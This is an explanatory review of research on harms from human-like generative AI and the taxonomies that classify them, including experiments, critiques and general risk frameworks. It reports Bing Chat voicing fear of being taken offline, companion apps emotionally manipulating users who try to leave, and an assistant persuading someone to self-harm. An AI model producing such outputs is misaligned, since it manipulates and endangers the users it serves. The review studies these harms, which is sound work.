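# Harms from human-like generative AI: the existing taxonomies and what they cover

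## Human-like design, anthropomorphism and what a harm taxonomy does

Generative AI systems produce text, speech or images in response to what a person types or says. Many imitate people. They have a name and a voice, refer to themselves as "I", store what a user typed last week, and produce sentences about their own feelings. Researchers have linked this imitation to several kinds of harm, from misplaced trust to emotional dependence. Some have published harm taxonomies, which sort the ways a technology can hurt people into categories.

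Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, once wrote about the chance that "they" would take it offline for being a bad chatbot, ending with "I hope they won't. I fear they will." DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reprint the reply in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*. They took it from a news article, one of 50 sources they searched for chatbot output that somebody had called human-like or harmful.

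Human-like design means the features of a system that imitate people, such as a name, a voice, "I", stated feelings or memory of the user. The "I", "hope" and "fear" in Bing Chat's output are examples, and anyone can check that they are there. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. It happens in the observer, so one person can read the same eight words and believe that Bing Chat is afraid while another does not.

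Human-like design and anthropomorphism can each occur without the other. In *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) point out that people see happy or sad faces in car headlights, and that a human-like design may give people false expectations of what it can do even if nobody anthropomorphises it. Phillips and de Visser (2026) make the same distinction for robots in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*. They imagine a robot with eyes that moves away when a person approaches. One onlooker concludes that it is frightened, while another sees the same design and concludes that it is politely making room.

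Researchers can measure human-like design and anthropomorphism separately. Phillips and de Visser list a database that scores robots on 16 human-like features of appearance. A 30-item questionnaire instead scores people on how readily they attribute emotions, intentions or free will to technology, animals and nature. Another questionnaire combines items about design and attribution in a single scale. Phillips and de Visser object to this sort of mixing because it hides whether an effect came from the design, which an engineer can change, or from the attribution.

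### Why people anthropomorphise

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, set out a psychological theory of when people anthropomorphise, based on three factors. The first, "elicited agent knowledge", is what people know about human beings, which is the knowledge they have most of and use first. People should anthropomorphise more when this knowledge comes easily to mind and seems to fit. The second, "effectance motivation", is the wish to explain and understand what another agent is doing, so people should anthropomorphise more when they want to deal competently with something. The third, "sociality motivation", is the desire for contact and affiliation, so people should anthropomorphise more when they lack connection to other people.

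Small cues can be enough to trigger the first factor; Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*, a plain-language account of Epley's work, mentions eyes and a voice. A chatbot that writes fluently about its fears gives a much stronger cue. The third factor matters most for harm, since it suggests that lonely people, who have the most reason to seek out an AI companion, are also the most likely to see it as a person. (An AI companion is a system that gives a person companionship as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not anyone designed it to.) *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) cites some evidence for the link with loneliness. In one experiment, participants whom the researchers had made more aware of their own loneliness saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human-like.

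Very simple programs can trigger anthropomorphism. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. It looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, matched the sentence to a template for that keyword, and moved parts of it into a stock reply. For example, it kept "you hate me" from "It seems that you hate me", swapped the pronouns, and put "What makes you think" in front. When a user typed that her boyfriend called her depressed, it printed "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED", so a program that only rearranged words also stated a feeling. Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats, since the listener assumes the request has a purpose. He called any insight that users credited to the program "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

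The ELIZA effect is the habit of reading more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. The original evidence for it is largely anecdotal. Weizenbaum wrote in a 1976 book that he had not expected such brief exposure to such a simple program to cause delusional thinking in normal people. But Sherry Turkle, the sociologist who popularised the term, noticed that many users avoided questions they knew would make ELIZA talk nonsense, so they were helping to maintain an illusion they recognised.

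In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University published a controlled test of whether people treat computers socially even when they know better. A computer gave students 20 facts about American culture, set them a 12-question test, told them which answers were right, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer's performance, some on the same machine, some on an identical machine in another room, and some on paper. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings, averaging 5.6 against 4.5 from those who used the machine in the other room. People likewise rate a teacher more kindly when the teacher asks for feedback in person than when a third party asks. The students were experienced computer users, and people in these experiments denied that they were being polite. Nass and his colleagues concluded that people apply social rules to computers automatically,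 an idea known as "computers are social actors".

The finding rests on about ten students per condition, and it has not held up well. In the first direct replication, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) tested 132 participants and found an average of 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar attributes the original result to novelty, since a computer that commented on anyone's performance was strange in the early 1990s and is ordinary now. If so, chatbots will also lose their social effect, perhaps within a generation. Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people's ratings of intimacy with a chatbot fell from one conversation to the next, but grants that there are other possible explanations for the failed replication. For example, participants today may assume that networked computers share their answers, and so may have been polite on both.

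*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* acknowledges the failed replication but still expects people to respond socially to chatbots, because chatbots are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. The second reason seems stronger, since Nass's team had deliberately removed human-like features from their computer, which had no face or voice and called itself "this computer", never "I". Heyselaar's result is therefore evidence against the claim that people treat every computer socially, but it tells us little about how they treat a system that produces sentences like "I fear they will".

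Knowing that a system is a machine may not do much to protect people from seeing a mind in it. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind that coherent and emotional language gives, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They suggest that ordinary grammar adds to this impression, since the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker. The proposal is conceptual and not a measurement, but it fits the behaviour of Turkle's ELIZA users, who responded this way even though they knew ELIZA was a program.

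### Where human-like output comes from

Companies deliberately give AI systems some of their human-like features. Akbulut and colleagues include names, human voices and visual appearance in this group, along with smaller touches such as emojis and the "typing" icon familiar from messaging apps. Older voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa also had personalities of this kind, with playfulness and jokes that designers wrote by hand.

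A chatbot built on a large language model gets much of its human-like manner from its training data, an enormous body of text written mostly by people describing their fears, meals and childhoods. The model learns to predict the next word in this text, so it can produce a sentence about fear even if no designer asked for one. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis of dialogue data that developers commonly use for training. About a fifth of the dialogues contained something that would be anthropomorphic coming from a machine, such as a claim to have cried at a film.

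Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to behave in particular ways. In one common method, people compare alternative answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Akbulut and colleagues write that fine-tuning for qualities such as helpfulness may unintentionally "fold" human-like cues into a model, but they do not measure how often this happens. One plausible explanation is that raters prefer warm answers to flat ones, and warm answers in English tend to use the first person and express feelings. Fine-tuning can also reduce human-like cues. Developers train most general-purpose assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT, sold for many tasks rather than for companionship) to deny being sentient, though the assistants still lapse occasionally.

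Phillips and de Visser count as human-like only those elements that somebody designed to mimic people. That definition works for a robot's eyes but not for Bing Chat's reply, which Microsoft very likely never planned. For chatbots, it makes more sense to count unplanned features too. A company that sees expressions of fear in its model's output during testing and releases the model anyway has made a design decision, however the behavior arose. The origin of a feature does affect the remedy. A developer can delete a typing icon, but removing a behavior learned in training usually means changing the model's training or instructions and then testing whether the behavior has gone.

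### What a harm taxonomy is for, and what it sorts

Before release, a developer can use a harm taxonomy to identify the kinds of harm a new product might cause, including some that nobody has yet observed. Akbulut and colleagues list several of these, such as a widespread preference for AI company over human company, but concede that hypothetical risks alone cannot guide development.

Testing needs categories that two people can apply in the same way. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), for example, researchers used GPT, OpenAI's language model, to write the user's side of short chats with six companion apps. After an app had replied four times, they sent it a goodbye picked at random from a prepared set, and they collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app. Two coders sorted the 1,200 replies into six manipulation tactics, which makes it possible to count how often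 each tactic appears and compare the apps.

Incident reporting also depends on categories. Two parents may describe the same event in different words, and a database will count their reports together only if its form has a category that covers both. A harm without a category goes under "other" and drops out of the statistics. Regulators need terms precise enough to prohibit or require something. Díaz and colleagues describe these risks as controlled at several levels, from law through industry standards and company policy to the individual worker, and they find gaps in knowledge at every level.

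However, authors use "taxonomy" for lists of quite different things, so the category Bing Chat's reply falls into depends on the list.

DeVrio and colleagues classify features of text. They reviewed their sources in batches of ten until no new type of expression appeared, extracted 395 exchanges, and identified 19 types. One is the expression of vulnerability, wording that suggests a system could be emotionally hurt, and "I fear they will" is a good example. DeVrio and colleagues expressly leave aside how these types of expression relate to harm.

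*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* classifies behaviours, specifically what a system does when a user tries to leave. If a user typed "I think I'll log off now" and received Bing Chat's sentences about fear, a coder would probably mark the reply as "emotional neglect", the category for replies implying that the user's departure hurts the chatbot. The same words would not count in the middle of a conversation about search results.

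Other taxonomies classify hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm but are not themselves harm. Díaz and colleagues treat anthropomorphism as a hazard. A reader's belief that Bing Chat is afraid, for example, could lead to harm even though it has not yet harmed the reader.

Any loss to the user comes later, if at all. Akbulut and colleagues describe users who feel responsible for a system's "well-being", feel guilty when they cannot meet its supposed needs, and may compulsively check on it at the expense of the rest of their lives. This is a relational harm, which arises within, or because of, a user's felt relationship with an AI system. Many statements other than Bing Chat's could lead to it.

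Finally, a taxonomy can sort harms by who suffers them. Compulsive use might hurt a partner or child who loses the user's attention. People with no connection to the user can also be harmed. Akbulut and colleagues mention the worry that voice assistants with female voices by default reinforce stereotypes, which would harm women who may never have spoken to one.

Comparing the lengths of these lists is therefore not very useful. A list of nineteen types of expression does not cover more harm than a list of six tactics just because it is longer, and a taxonomy of features that contains no harms may still serve its purpose.

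### Four questions for judging coverage

Coverage is the extent to which a taxonomy's categories include the harms that people have documented in a given product or alleged against it. Four questions help to assess coverage, though readers could reasonably classify borderline cases differently.

1. Does the taxonomy have a category for the harm? Broad categories make this harder to answer than it looks. A heading such as "overreliance" could be stretched to take in a user's guilt over a frightened chatbot, but nobody who later counted cases under that heading would know that the guilt was there.

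2. Does it name the design feature behind the harm? "Emotional dependence" on its own gives a developer something to worry about and nothing to change. If the taxonomy ties the dependence to stated feelings, or to memory of the user, the developer can alter the feature and see whether the harm becomes rarer.

3. Does it include the person harmed, even if that person is not the user? Díaz and colleagues count indirect contact as well as direct use, for example when someone reads AI-generated content online. A taxonomy written entirely around "the user" has no obvious place for that reader, or for the compulsive user's child.

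4. Does it say how grave or frequent the harm is, or how to measure it? Akbulut and colleagues stress that some cues encourage anthropomorphism more than others, and that much anthropomorphism does no harm at all, so a bare list can put a trivial annoyance next to a suicide. Díaz and colleagues report that measuring the harms of human-like features remains difficult and that no standard method of evaluation exists. A taxonomy that fails on this question may simply reflect how little anyone has measured.

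## The argument for treating human-like design as a safety issue

In *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF*, Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can fully understand the social impact of generative AI without understanding the impact of systems that seem human. The title comes from a reply that Pi, a chatbot, generated for a Reddit user, inviting the user to consider it a "cyber BFF" (best friend forever). They call such systems "anthropomorphic AI", meaning systems whose output people perceive as human-like. The argument has four steps:

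1. Many generative AI systems, by design or not, produce output that people perceive as human-like, such as claims to have eaten pizza or fallen in love.
2. Such output can change how people treat a system. They may overestimate what it can do, rely on it when it is wrong, hold it morally responsible, or develop emotional dependence (relying on it for emotional support even though this hurts them).
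3. Researchers can easily overlook some of these risks if they concentrate on better-known problems such as fairness.
4. A map of the social impact of generative AI is therefore incomplete unless it includes the impact of anthropomorphic AI.

This conclusion is about what researchers should study. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that human-like systems are bad in general, and they allow that some human-like behaviour may be desirable. Their argument depends mostly on the claim that human-like output changes how people act, since otherwise there would be little impact to map. They support this claim with earlier studies and ran no experiment of their own. In 2025 they published a longer version, *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF*, on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It adds news reports of suicides and of emotional dependence.

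Both versions draw an analogy with fairness. Once AI researchers treated fairness as a central concern, they worked out more clearly how a system can be unfair, built tools to measure and reduce unfairness, and examined their own assumptions. Cheng and colleagues expect similar gains from attention to human-likeness. The analogy fits the early stages of research well, because both subjects begin with a vague concept that people define in competing ways. It is less useful for deciding what developers should do. Unfairness is bad by definition, so less of it is better, but some human-like behavior, such as a chatbot writing "please", is harmless.

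The paper ends with four directions for research. One is to define human-like behaviour more precisely, since the same sentence can seem human for several reasons. For example, a chatbot wrote that "heartfelt exchanges" felt "authentic and significant to me". One reader might infer that it has emotions and grow attached to it, while another might infer that it is self-aware and expect too much of it. Researchers also need more exact words for what systems do. The ICLR version objects to "hallucination" and "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy) because these words can imply intentions that a program does not have.

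Cheng and colleagues also want researchers to examine the practices that make systems human-like. For example, nobody asks the people who rate chatbot answers for training whether an answer that would be good from a person is also appropriate from a machine. A friendly remark that would be sincere from a friend may be hollow from a system that has no commitment behind it.

Finally, they call for tests of whether attempts to reduce human-likeness work. A common recommendation is that a chatbot should disclose that it is a machine, and the ICLR version quotes a familiar example: "As an AI language model, I do not have personal opinions or biases". This disclosure may make the system seem more human, because it is in the first person and implies that the system can examine itself and report what it finds. Expressions of uncertainty can also make a system seem more human. "It seems that Lusaka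 is the capital of Zambia" sounds like a person hedging, although adding "It may be true that" to an opinion about Taylor Swift makes the opinion sound more objective. These examples are plausible, but they are not measurements, and the paper leaves open whether disclosure works. A developer could avoid the first person by putting the notice in the interface, but this would not change how the rest of the conversation reads.

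### The consumer-protection version

Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, makes a blunter argument in *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report written within a year of ChatGPT's release. It accuses companies of building "counterfeit people" for commercial gain. People tend to trust and enjoy a product that seems human, which makes them easier to persuade and keeps them using it for longer. A company can take advantage even of users who know a chatbot is a machine, if they believe it has a mind.

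Public Citizen gives examples of the commercial motive for human-like design. According to Reuters, Microsoft expected that making Bing's responses more human would attract more users and therefore more advertisers. The head of Presto Voice, which makes chatbots that take drive-through orders, boasted that its system "upsells in every order". The report lists features that companies could remove, including first-person pronouns, "um" and "uh", human-like faces, personal opinions, and anecdotes that suggest a life outside the interface.

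In its report, Public Citizen separates low-risk human-like design, which makes a product more useful while misleading people as little as possible, from high-risk design, which adds little or no usefulness and encourages false beliefs that a company can exploit. It does not ask companies to remove everything human-like. For example, a GPS device's human-like voice is useful to a driver because it reads out directions.

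This argument needs different evidence from the one about mapping social impact. A company that profits from a false belief it encouraged has arguably wronged the user, even if there is no measurable injury. But Public Citizen also claims that human-like design makes people more trusting and more willing to buy, and its evidence for this is weaker. It relies on market research that mostly predates ChatGPT, and partly on the computer-politeness finding that Heyselaar later failed to replicate. The group has since moved on to drafting rules, and its *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) includes a model state law.

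### Experiments that vary human-likeness

To find out whether human-like design causes any of these effects, researchers have to give chatbots that differ in how human they seem to similar groups of people, then compare what the groups do. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. All four authors did the work at Google Research. In the first experiment, 1,100 people chatted with the model for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food, and almost 68% rated it as at least somewhat human-like. The second varied the chatbot's design for 2,400 people in six countries. The most human-like version had a human emoji and a name, wrote informally, varied its response speed, expressed warmth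 and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to a factual tone.

People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale. They also engaged with it more, by a modest 0.25 standard deviations, but did not trust it more. In a game with real incentives, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the amounts entrusted to the two versions differed by 0.002 standard deviations. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

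The abstract reports that human-like design increased anthropomorphism in every country, but the increase was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States and not in Egypt, India or Japan. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Brazilians reported more trust in the more human-like chatbot and were more likely to see it as a friend. In Japan, a version with the name and informal style but no added warmth lowered both ratings.

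Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that human-like design is not inherently risky. Their study cannot establish that, because its conversations were about food and lasted only a few minutes. They acknowledge that the result may not hold for medical advice or a personal crisis. They also set guardrails against deceptive claims, such as having a body and emotions, so participants probably saw no statements like Bing Chat's "I fear they will".

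A smaller experiment suggests why trust did not change. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 to be more or less warm and competent, or more or less empathetic, and asked 115 people to rate it on seven-point scales. Raising warmth from minimal to maximal increased perceived human-likeness by 1.3 points but trust by only 0.6. Raising competence by the same step increased trust by 2.3 points and had no significant effect on perceived human-likeness. Replies that seemed to share the user's feelings made the chatbot seem more human but no more trustworthy. The large effect of competence is partly to be expected, since few people would trust a chatbot prompted to be incompetent. Still, it fits the cross-country result, where human-like design did not change how competent people thought the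 chatbot was.

Ratings of trust may not predict what people do when a chatbot is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could check the facts themselves. Some had a friendly chatbot that used emojis, and the rest had a neutral one. When the answer was wrong, people with the friendly chatbot had about twice the odds of agreeing with it (p = .030). They were not significantly less likely to check, and their overall accuracy was about the same.

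Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth makes people more likely to trust a chatbot when they are uncertain. However, the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Warmth may make people agree with the chatbot more, whether or not it is right. That would still produce miscalibrated trust (trust higher or lower than a system's reliability warrants), but the damage would depend on how often the system was wrong. Warmth also had no significant effect in the paper's eight other regression models, so the finding needs replication.

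### Attachment over a month

People may need weeks to become attached to a chatbot. The best evidence on this comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a project of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers altered an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its output in a chosen direction. Adding the vector produced more humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. Subtracting it made the output colder and more formal. They varied the vector's strength to make five versions of the model, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), and compared them like doses of a drug.

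They assigned 2,028 British adults one version each to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The table gives the average difference between the warmer and colder versions for people who used one all month.

| Outcome (100-point scales) | Warmer minus colder versions |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
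| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |

Attachment peaked at a moderate strength of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The median model released in 2025 scored about +0.28 on the same measure, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the peak.

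People also tired of the warmer versions. Their initial 11-point lead in how engaging people found them shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session, partly because people came to like the colder versions more. Sadness at the end of conversations increased. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warmer version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional topics.

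After a month, the warmer versions had no detectable average effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). They improved mood by 2.5 points right after a conversation, but that benefit shrank over the weeks.

The steering vector changed many features together, so a developer cannot tell from the results whether the humour, the claimed experiences or the interest in the user caused the attachment. Kirk and colleagues varied memory separately, by giving some versions access to the user's earlier chats, and it made little difference to most outcomes.

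*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also found no significant average effect on social health or loneliness. The study assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika, a companion app, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. People who anthropomorphised Replika more reported a larger impact on their relationships, but the measure counted helpful and harmful impacts alike. The researchers also could not randomly assign people to anthropomorphise, so something else about these people may explain the link.

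The evidence that human-like design increases attachment is fairly good, while the evidence on trust is mixed. No experiment reviewed here found that human-like design left the average adult worse off. But severe harm is rare, and experiments on a few thousand carefully monitored volunteers are unlikely to detect it. The evidence of severe harm comes from individual cases, including the suicides Maeda and Stark discuss in *Anthropomorphism as Social Affordance*. A case can show that something terrible happened during heavy use of a chatbot, but not whether it would still have happened with a less human-like one.

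### Objections and replies

Much anthropomorphism is harmless, and some is useful. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue that, given their results, companies can use human-like features to improve products in low-risk settings. Cheng and colleagues and Public Citizen can accept this, since neither objects to human-likeness as such. Their best reply is that developers should judge each feature separately. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026) includes such a proposal, under which developers would weigh a feature's risks against its benefits, consider vulnerable users and test for harm in a controlled setting.

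In the month-long trial, participants rated the warmer versions no more helpful than the colder ones, yet became more attached to them. If usefulness separates low-risk from high-risk design, much of that warmth is high-risk. This might not apply to a character in a game, where warmth may be part of what the user wants.

Other critics object that people gain from AI companionship and should be free to choose it. Demand is high. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 76% of people in the first cross-country experiment wanted AI to be more human-like than the chatbot they had just used. *Tool or Companion?* (Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) cites some evidence of better mood and short-term relief from loneliness, alongside reports of emotional dependence and self-harm.

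One reply to the argument from choice is that early preferences are a poor guide to what people will value later. Someone who chooses a chatbot after one conversation sees a warm one at its most attractive, and using it can increase the desire for more. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because adults are free to choose many things that do nothing for their health, and people who seek out a companion may benefit more than people whom researchers assign to one. Protective measures can also hurt users. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) reports interviews in which users of AI companions described content filters and other safety measures as stigmatising and disempowering. The argument from choice is much weaker for children.

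A more basic difficulty is that nobody quite knows what a less human-like chatbot would be. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that language is "innately human" because people have long produced it for other people and often about people. They add that any definition of less human language could imply that some groups of people speak in a less human way than others.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a wholly non-human chatbot, but a developer can remove "I have a child" from a model's output without solving it. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), participants edited text to make it less human-like, for example by removing expressions of empathy, claims of physical experience and wording that suggested a remembered past. The steering vector also made output colder with very little loss of coherence. But a developer can make a model too cold. Of the people who chose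 to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the trial, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version.

### Safety or accountability

Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, agree that human-like systems cause harm but think "safety" is the wrong frame for it. They say people who talk about AI safety treat relational harms as malfunctions or user mistakes, and try to fix them with technical adjustments and disclosures. Maeda and Buening argue that the harm comes from the product doing what its maker intended. A human-like feature draws the user into a one-sided relationship and holds their attention, from which the company profits. The harm then builds up as the user becomes more attached, which Maeda and Buening call "harm creep."

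They also suggest that safety work can make the problem worse. Training a chatbot to have a caring, well-behaved personality may make it easier to become attached to. A disclosure shifts responsibility to the user, who can no longer complain of not knowing. They call this "safety theater" and propose outside monitoring and limits on what companies can gain from engagement.

Other critics make related points about responsibility. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) accuses institutions of hypocrisy for designing systems that encourage attachment and then judging which users have become too attached. Freire and colleagues warn that a company could escape blame by attributing a failure to its AI "agent". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* finds a similar risk in legislation that describes tools as "making" decisions, which draws attention away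 from the people who built and deployed them.

The month-long trial somewhat supports the idea of harm creep. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the four weeks, and faster with the warmer versions. Developers usually train models on preferences that people express after a single interaction, when warmth is most appealing, so ordinary training could produce attachment without anything going wrong. The claim that safety measures deepen attachment has less support. Maeda and Buening offer it as a possibility, and none of the experiments above tested it.

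Maeda and Buening also draw too sharp a contrast between safety and accountability, though they ask for better safety measures as well as accountability. Safety engineers also deal with products that are dangerous when they work as designed, and Díaz and colleagues treat anthropomorphism as a hazard of this kind. To hold a company responsible, a court or regulator will usually need evidence of how the company's design affected people, and Cheng and colleagues call for this kind of research. Maeda and Buening's critique still adds a reason to ask whether a taxonomy names the design feature behind a harm, since the company's part is missing from a category such as "overreliance".

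## Human-likeness in general taxonomies of AI risk

General taxonomies of AI risk have to cover weapons, fraud and carbon emissions as well as users' attachment to chatbots, so they devote little space to human-like design. Those that mention it usually place it in a broader category, often "overreliance".

### DeepMind's taxonomies of 2021 and 2023

Anthropomorphism once had its own entry in a general taxonomy of AI risk, the 2021 paper *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* by Laura Weidinger of the AI company DeepMind and her colleagues. The paper sorted risks into six areas. Under harms from human-computer interaction, it warned that people who anthropomorphise a language model may rely on it too much or use it unsafely.

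Two years later Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, combined this and other taxonomies into one for generative AI, covering images, audio and video as well as text. It also has six areas:

1. Representation and toxicity harms, such as stereotypes and abusive content.
2. Misinformation harms, in which people come to hold false beliefs.
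3. Information and safety harms, such as leaks of private data or dangerous instructions.
4. Malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks.
5. Human autonomy and integrity harms, in which a system compromises people's agency or escapes meaningful human control.
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as greater inequality and carbon emissions.

Human-computer interaction is no longer an area, and anthropomorphism no longer has an entry. Overreliance is listed under human autonomy and integrity, and its definition covers people who become "emotionally or materially dependent on the model". Its only example, a hypothetical one, is about losing critical thinking skills through excessive use and doesn't illustrate emotional dependence.

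A neighbouring entry comes closer to a relational harm, though its title, "persuasion and manipulation", gives little sign that a felt relationship is involved. Its example is a case reported in 2023, in which a personalised AI assistant persuaded someone to harm themselves. In a shorter version of the taxonomy, Weidinger and colleagues use the same news report to illustrate a system that becomes a "trusted partner" and uses this rapport to nudge a person into unsafe behaviour.

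Weidinger and colleagues mention anthropomorphism when they discuss testing, though not in their list of harms. They suggest experiments on "overtrust", which people may develop because a system has anthropomorphic cues. A list of harms can reasonably omit anthropomorphism because it is a hazard rather than a harm, but the definition of overreliance does not mention those cues either.

The paper also reviews the safety tests for generative AI that its authors knew of in October 2023. Few tested for harms to human autonomy and integrity, and few observed people using a system, since most examined only the system's output. An experiment on whether a warm chatbot makes its users dependent would help fill both gaps, as Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial has since begun to do.

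### The MIT AI Risk Repository

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for documents that classify AI risks, copied out each risk, and sorted the risks into a taxonomy of seven domains and 24 subdomains. The March 2026 version of the paper covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers, most of them at MIT and the University of Queensland, add new documents to their database from time to time.

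The repository's taxonomy began as a 2022 version of Weidinger's language-model taxonomy, which still had an area for human-computer interaction, and was changed wherever a risk did not fit. Human-computer interaction remained as one of the seven domains. Because the repository inherited this domain, its presence is weak evidence that researchers independently consider it a natural category.

Of the domain's two subdomains, only "Overreliance and unsafe use" mentions anthropomorphism. Its definition in *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the MIT AI Risk Repository's website, begins with "users anthropomorphizing, trusting, or relying on AI systems", which can lead to emotional or material dependence and to inappropriate relationships with a system. It also mentions weaker social ties, the exploitation of trust by malicious actors, and the use of AI in situations such as a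 medical emergency.

The repository does cover relational harm, but groups it with other kinds of harm. The same subdomain includes a user who neglects friends for an AI companion, a patient who follows bad advice in an emergency, and a person whose trust a criminal exploits to collect personal information. Its definition describes users as anthropomorphising, trusting and relying on AI, but doesn't mention any design feature that encourages them to do so, as one would expect from Maeda and Buening's critique.

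The other subdomain, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people delegating important decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce people's control. It has less to do with human-likeness. For example, a program that ranks job applicants can take a decision away from a manager even if the program has no name or voice and its output never uses "I".

In the first version of the repository, 41% of the 43 source documents covered human-computer interaction, meaning they mentioned overreliance, loss of agency or both, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. The share that mentioned anthropomorphism was probably lower, and can't have been higher, because a document that discussed only the delegation of decisions would also count toward the 41%. The figure dates from 2024, and the collection has grown by 31 documents since. Such omissions are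 common, however, and the average document in the current version covers only eight of the 24 subdomains.

Slattery and colleagues limited what the repository can contain about human-like design by excluding documents about a single category of risk, a single sector or a very specific tool. These criteria would probably exclude a taxonomy devoted to AI companions, such as the one Zhang and colleagues developed because existing harm categories did not fit real companion chats. The repository therefore leaves out much of the most detailed work on the subject.

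They also assigned each risk to the single most relevant subdomain. Suppose a document lists the risk that an AI companion encourages a dependent user to self-harm. A coder could put this under overreliance, because of the dependence, or under "exposure to toxic content", which includes AI that encourages harmful acts. Either way, the risk would not be counted in the other subdomain. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would sort risks in the same way, and that the repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is.

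A separate part of the repository classifies risks by cause, including whether a human or an AI system was responsible. Attachment to a chatbot fits neither option well, because it depends on both the system's output and the user's response. The remaining option, "other", holds about a fifth of the risks. It includes risks that arise from interaction between people and AI, but also every risk whose cause is unclear. Slattery and colleagues remark that existing taxonomies rarely explain interactions between people and AI.

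### A government profile and an industry benchmark

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) refers to human-likeness more directly. Its *Generative AI Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), published in July 2024, is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use generative AI. One of the 12 risks it lists is "Human-AI Configuration". This covers arrangements or interactions in which people inappropriately anthropomorphise a system, become emotionally entangled with it, rely on it too much, or defer to automated output without good reason. It also covers "algorithmic aversion", an unjustified reluctance to use a system.

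"Emotional entanglement" describes what happens to some users of companion chatbots better than "overreliance" does, because a person can be deeply attached to a chatbot without relying on it for anything practical. But the "Human-AI Configuration" category combines problems that call for opposite remedies. Making a system seem warmer might reduce people's aversion to it but increase entanglement, and a company that reported progress on the category could mean that it had reduced either one. The profile is guidance and is not legally binding, unlike the statutes on companion chatbots that some legislatures have passed.

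AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has no such category. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, sends a chatbot thousands of prompts and grades its replies for 12 hazards:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- suicide and self-harm
- indiscriminate weapons
- hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property
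- sexual content and specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice

(MLCommons uses "hazard" in a narrower sense, for a type of dangerous content.)

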